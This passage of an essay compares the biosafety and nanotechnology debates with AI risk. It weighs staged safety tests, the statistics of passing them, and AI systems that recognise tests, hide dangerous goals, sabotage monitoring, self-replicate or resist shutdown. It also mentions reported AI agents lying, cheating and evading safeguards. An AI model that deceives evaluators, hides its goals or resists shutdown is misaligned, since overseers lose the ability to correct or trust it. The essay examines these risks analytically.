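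Researchers then tested some of the steps a disaster would require. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it disappeared from their guts within days. In a high-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into weakened bacteria. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and the mice didn't catch the virus. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments.

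These results concerned particular bacteria and genes, so they didn't prove that no engineered organism could cause an epidemic. The biologists also had an obvious interest in reaching a reassuring conclusion, but that interest couldn't affect how the mice responded, and other laboratories could repeat the tests. Opinion moved partly because of independent feedback on the question itself, which a robust consensus needs.

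### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The dispute about self-replicating nanotechnology went differently. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. Drexler calculated that, with enough materials, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people should give up research into technologies this dangerous.

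The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied that such machines were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler said his designs didn't use fingers like that, and pointed out that living cells already build molecules precisely. Their best-known exchange, in 2003, ended without agreement. In 2004 Drexler and a co-author argued that nanotechnology wouldn't need self-replicating machines, so nobody had a good reason to build them.

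Nobody has built the machines that Drexler described, and most people have stopped worrying about them. The lack of a disaster shows that Joy had less to fear in 2000 than he thought, at least in the short term. It doesn't show whether Drexler or Smalley was right about what was possible, or what would have happened if somebody had built the machines. Agreement that comes about because people lose interest is weak evidence of anything.

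Developers can test existing AI systems, as biologists tested bacteria, but the worst fears about AI concern systems that, like Drexler's machines, don't yet exist.

### What staged tests of AI could show

Developers could follow the biologists' example by testing each step towards a catastrophe separately, and building a more capable system only after the current one had passed. They could test whether a system can copy itself to another computer, or whether it breaks rules when it seems able to get away with it. To test their safeguards, they could have a system attempt sabotage and see whether the people monitoring it notice. Skeptics sometimes argue that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and these tests could show whether particular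 checkpoints work.

The results could also help to decide between Bostrom and Goertzel. If systems with bad goals usually revealed them through clumsy lies, that would support Goertzel's "sordid stumble". Baum and colleagues favored that view in 2017, partly because AI then was nowhere near able to deceive people with a web of lies. Planned Obsolescence says there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. We know about these examples because somebody noticed them. That fits Goertzel's view, but it also means the examples wouldn't include a successful treacherous turn.

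A system can pass every safety test and still fail many times once it is widely used. Suppose it completes 1,000 independent tests without doing anything dangerous. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this well, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so you could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.3%. But if people gave the system a million similar tasks a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous failures daily.

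This also assumes that the system behaves the same way outside the test. A bacterium can't tell whether it is in a mouse in a laboratory or a mouse in a field, but an AI system may be able to recognize a test. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is hiding dangerous goals. If your test would expose half of such systems and never raises a false alarm, a pass should lower your credence to

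(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

If the system can always recognize the test and behave well, a pass gives you no evidence and your credence should stay at 0.1. Researchers can estimate how good their tests are by training a system to hide a goal and asking colleagues to find it. But a more capable system might hide its goals in ways nobody had thought to practice detecting.

Testing can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the incidents of summer 2026 as evidence for arguments that were once theoretical, but the people who ran the test hadn't planned for it to involve another company's systems.

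The most important step is also the hardest to test. If developers are sure of winning, they can test whether they are able to shut down a system that resists, but they can't safely find out what happens when they lose. Tests on weaker systems may show a trend, such as safeguards failing more often as capabilities improve, but the trend could change once a system can resist everyone at once. The biologists could relax their rules after checking the steps that worried them most, but AI developers might pass every test they could safely run and still disagree about the test that was too dangerous to run.
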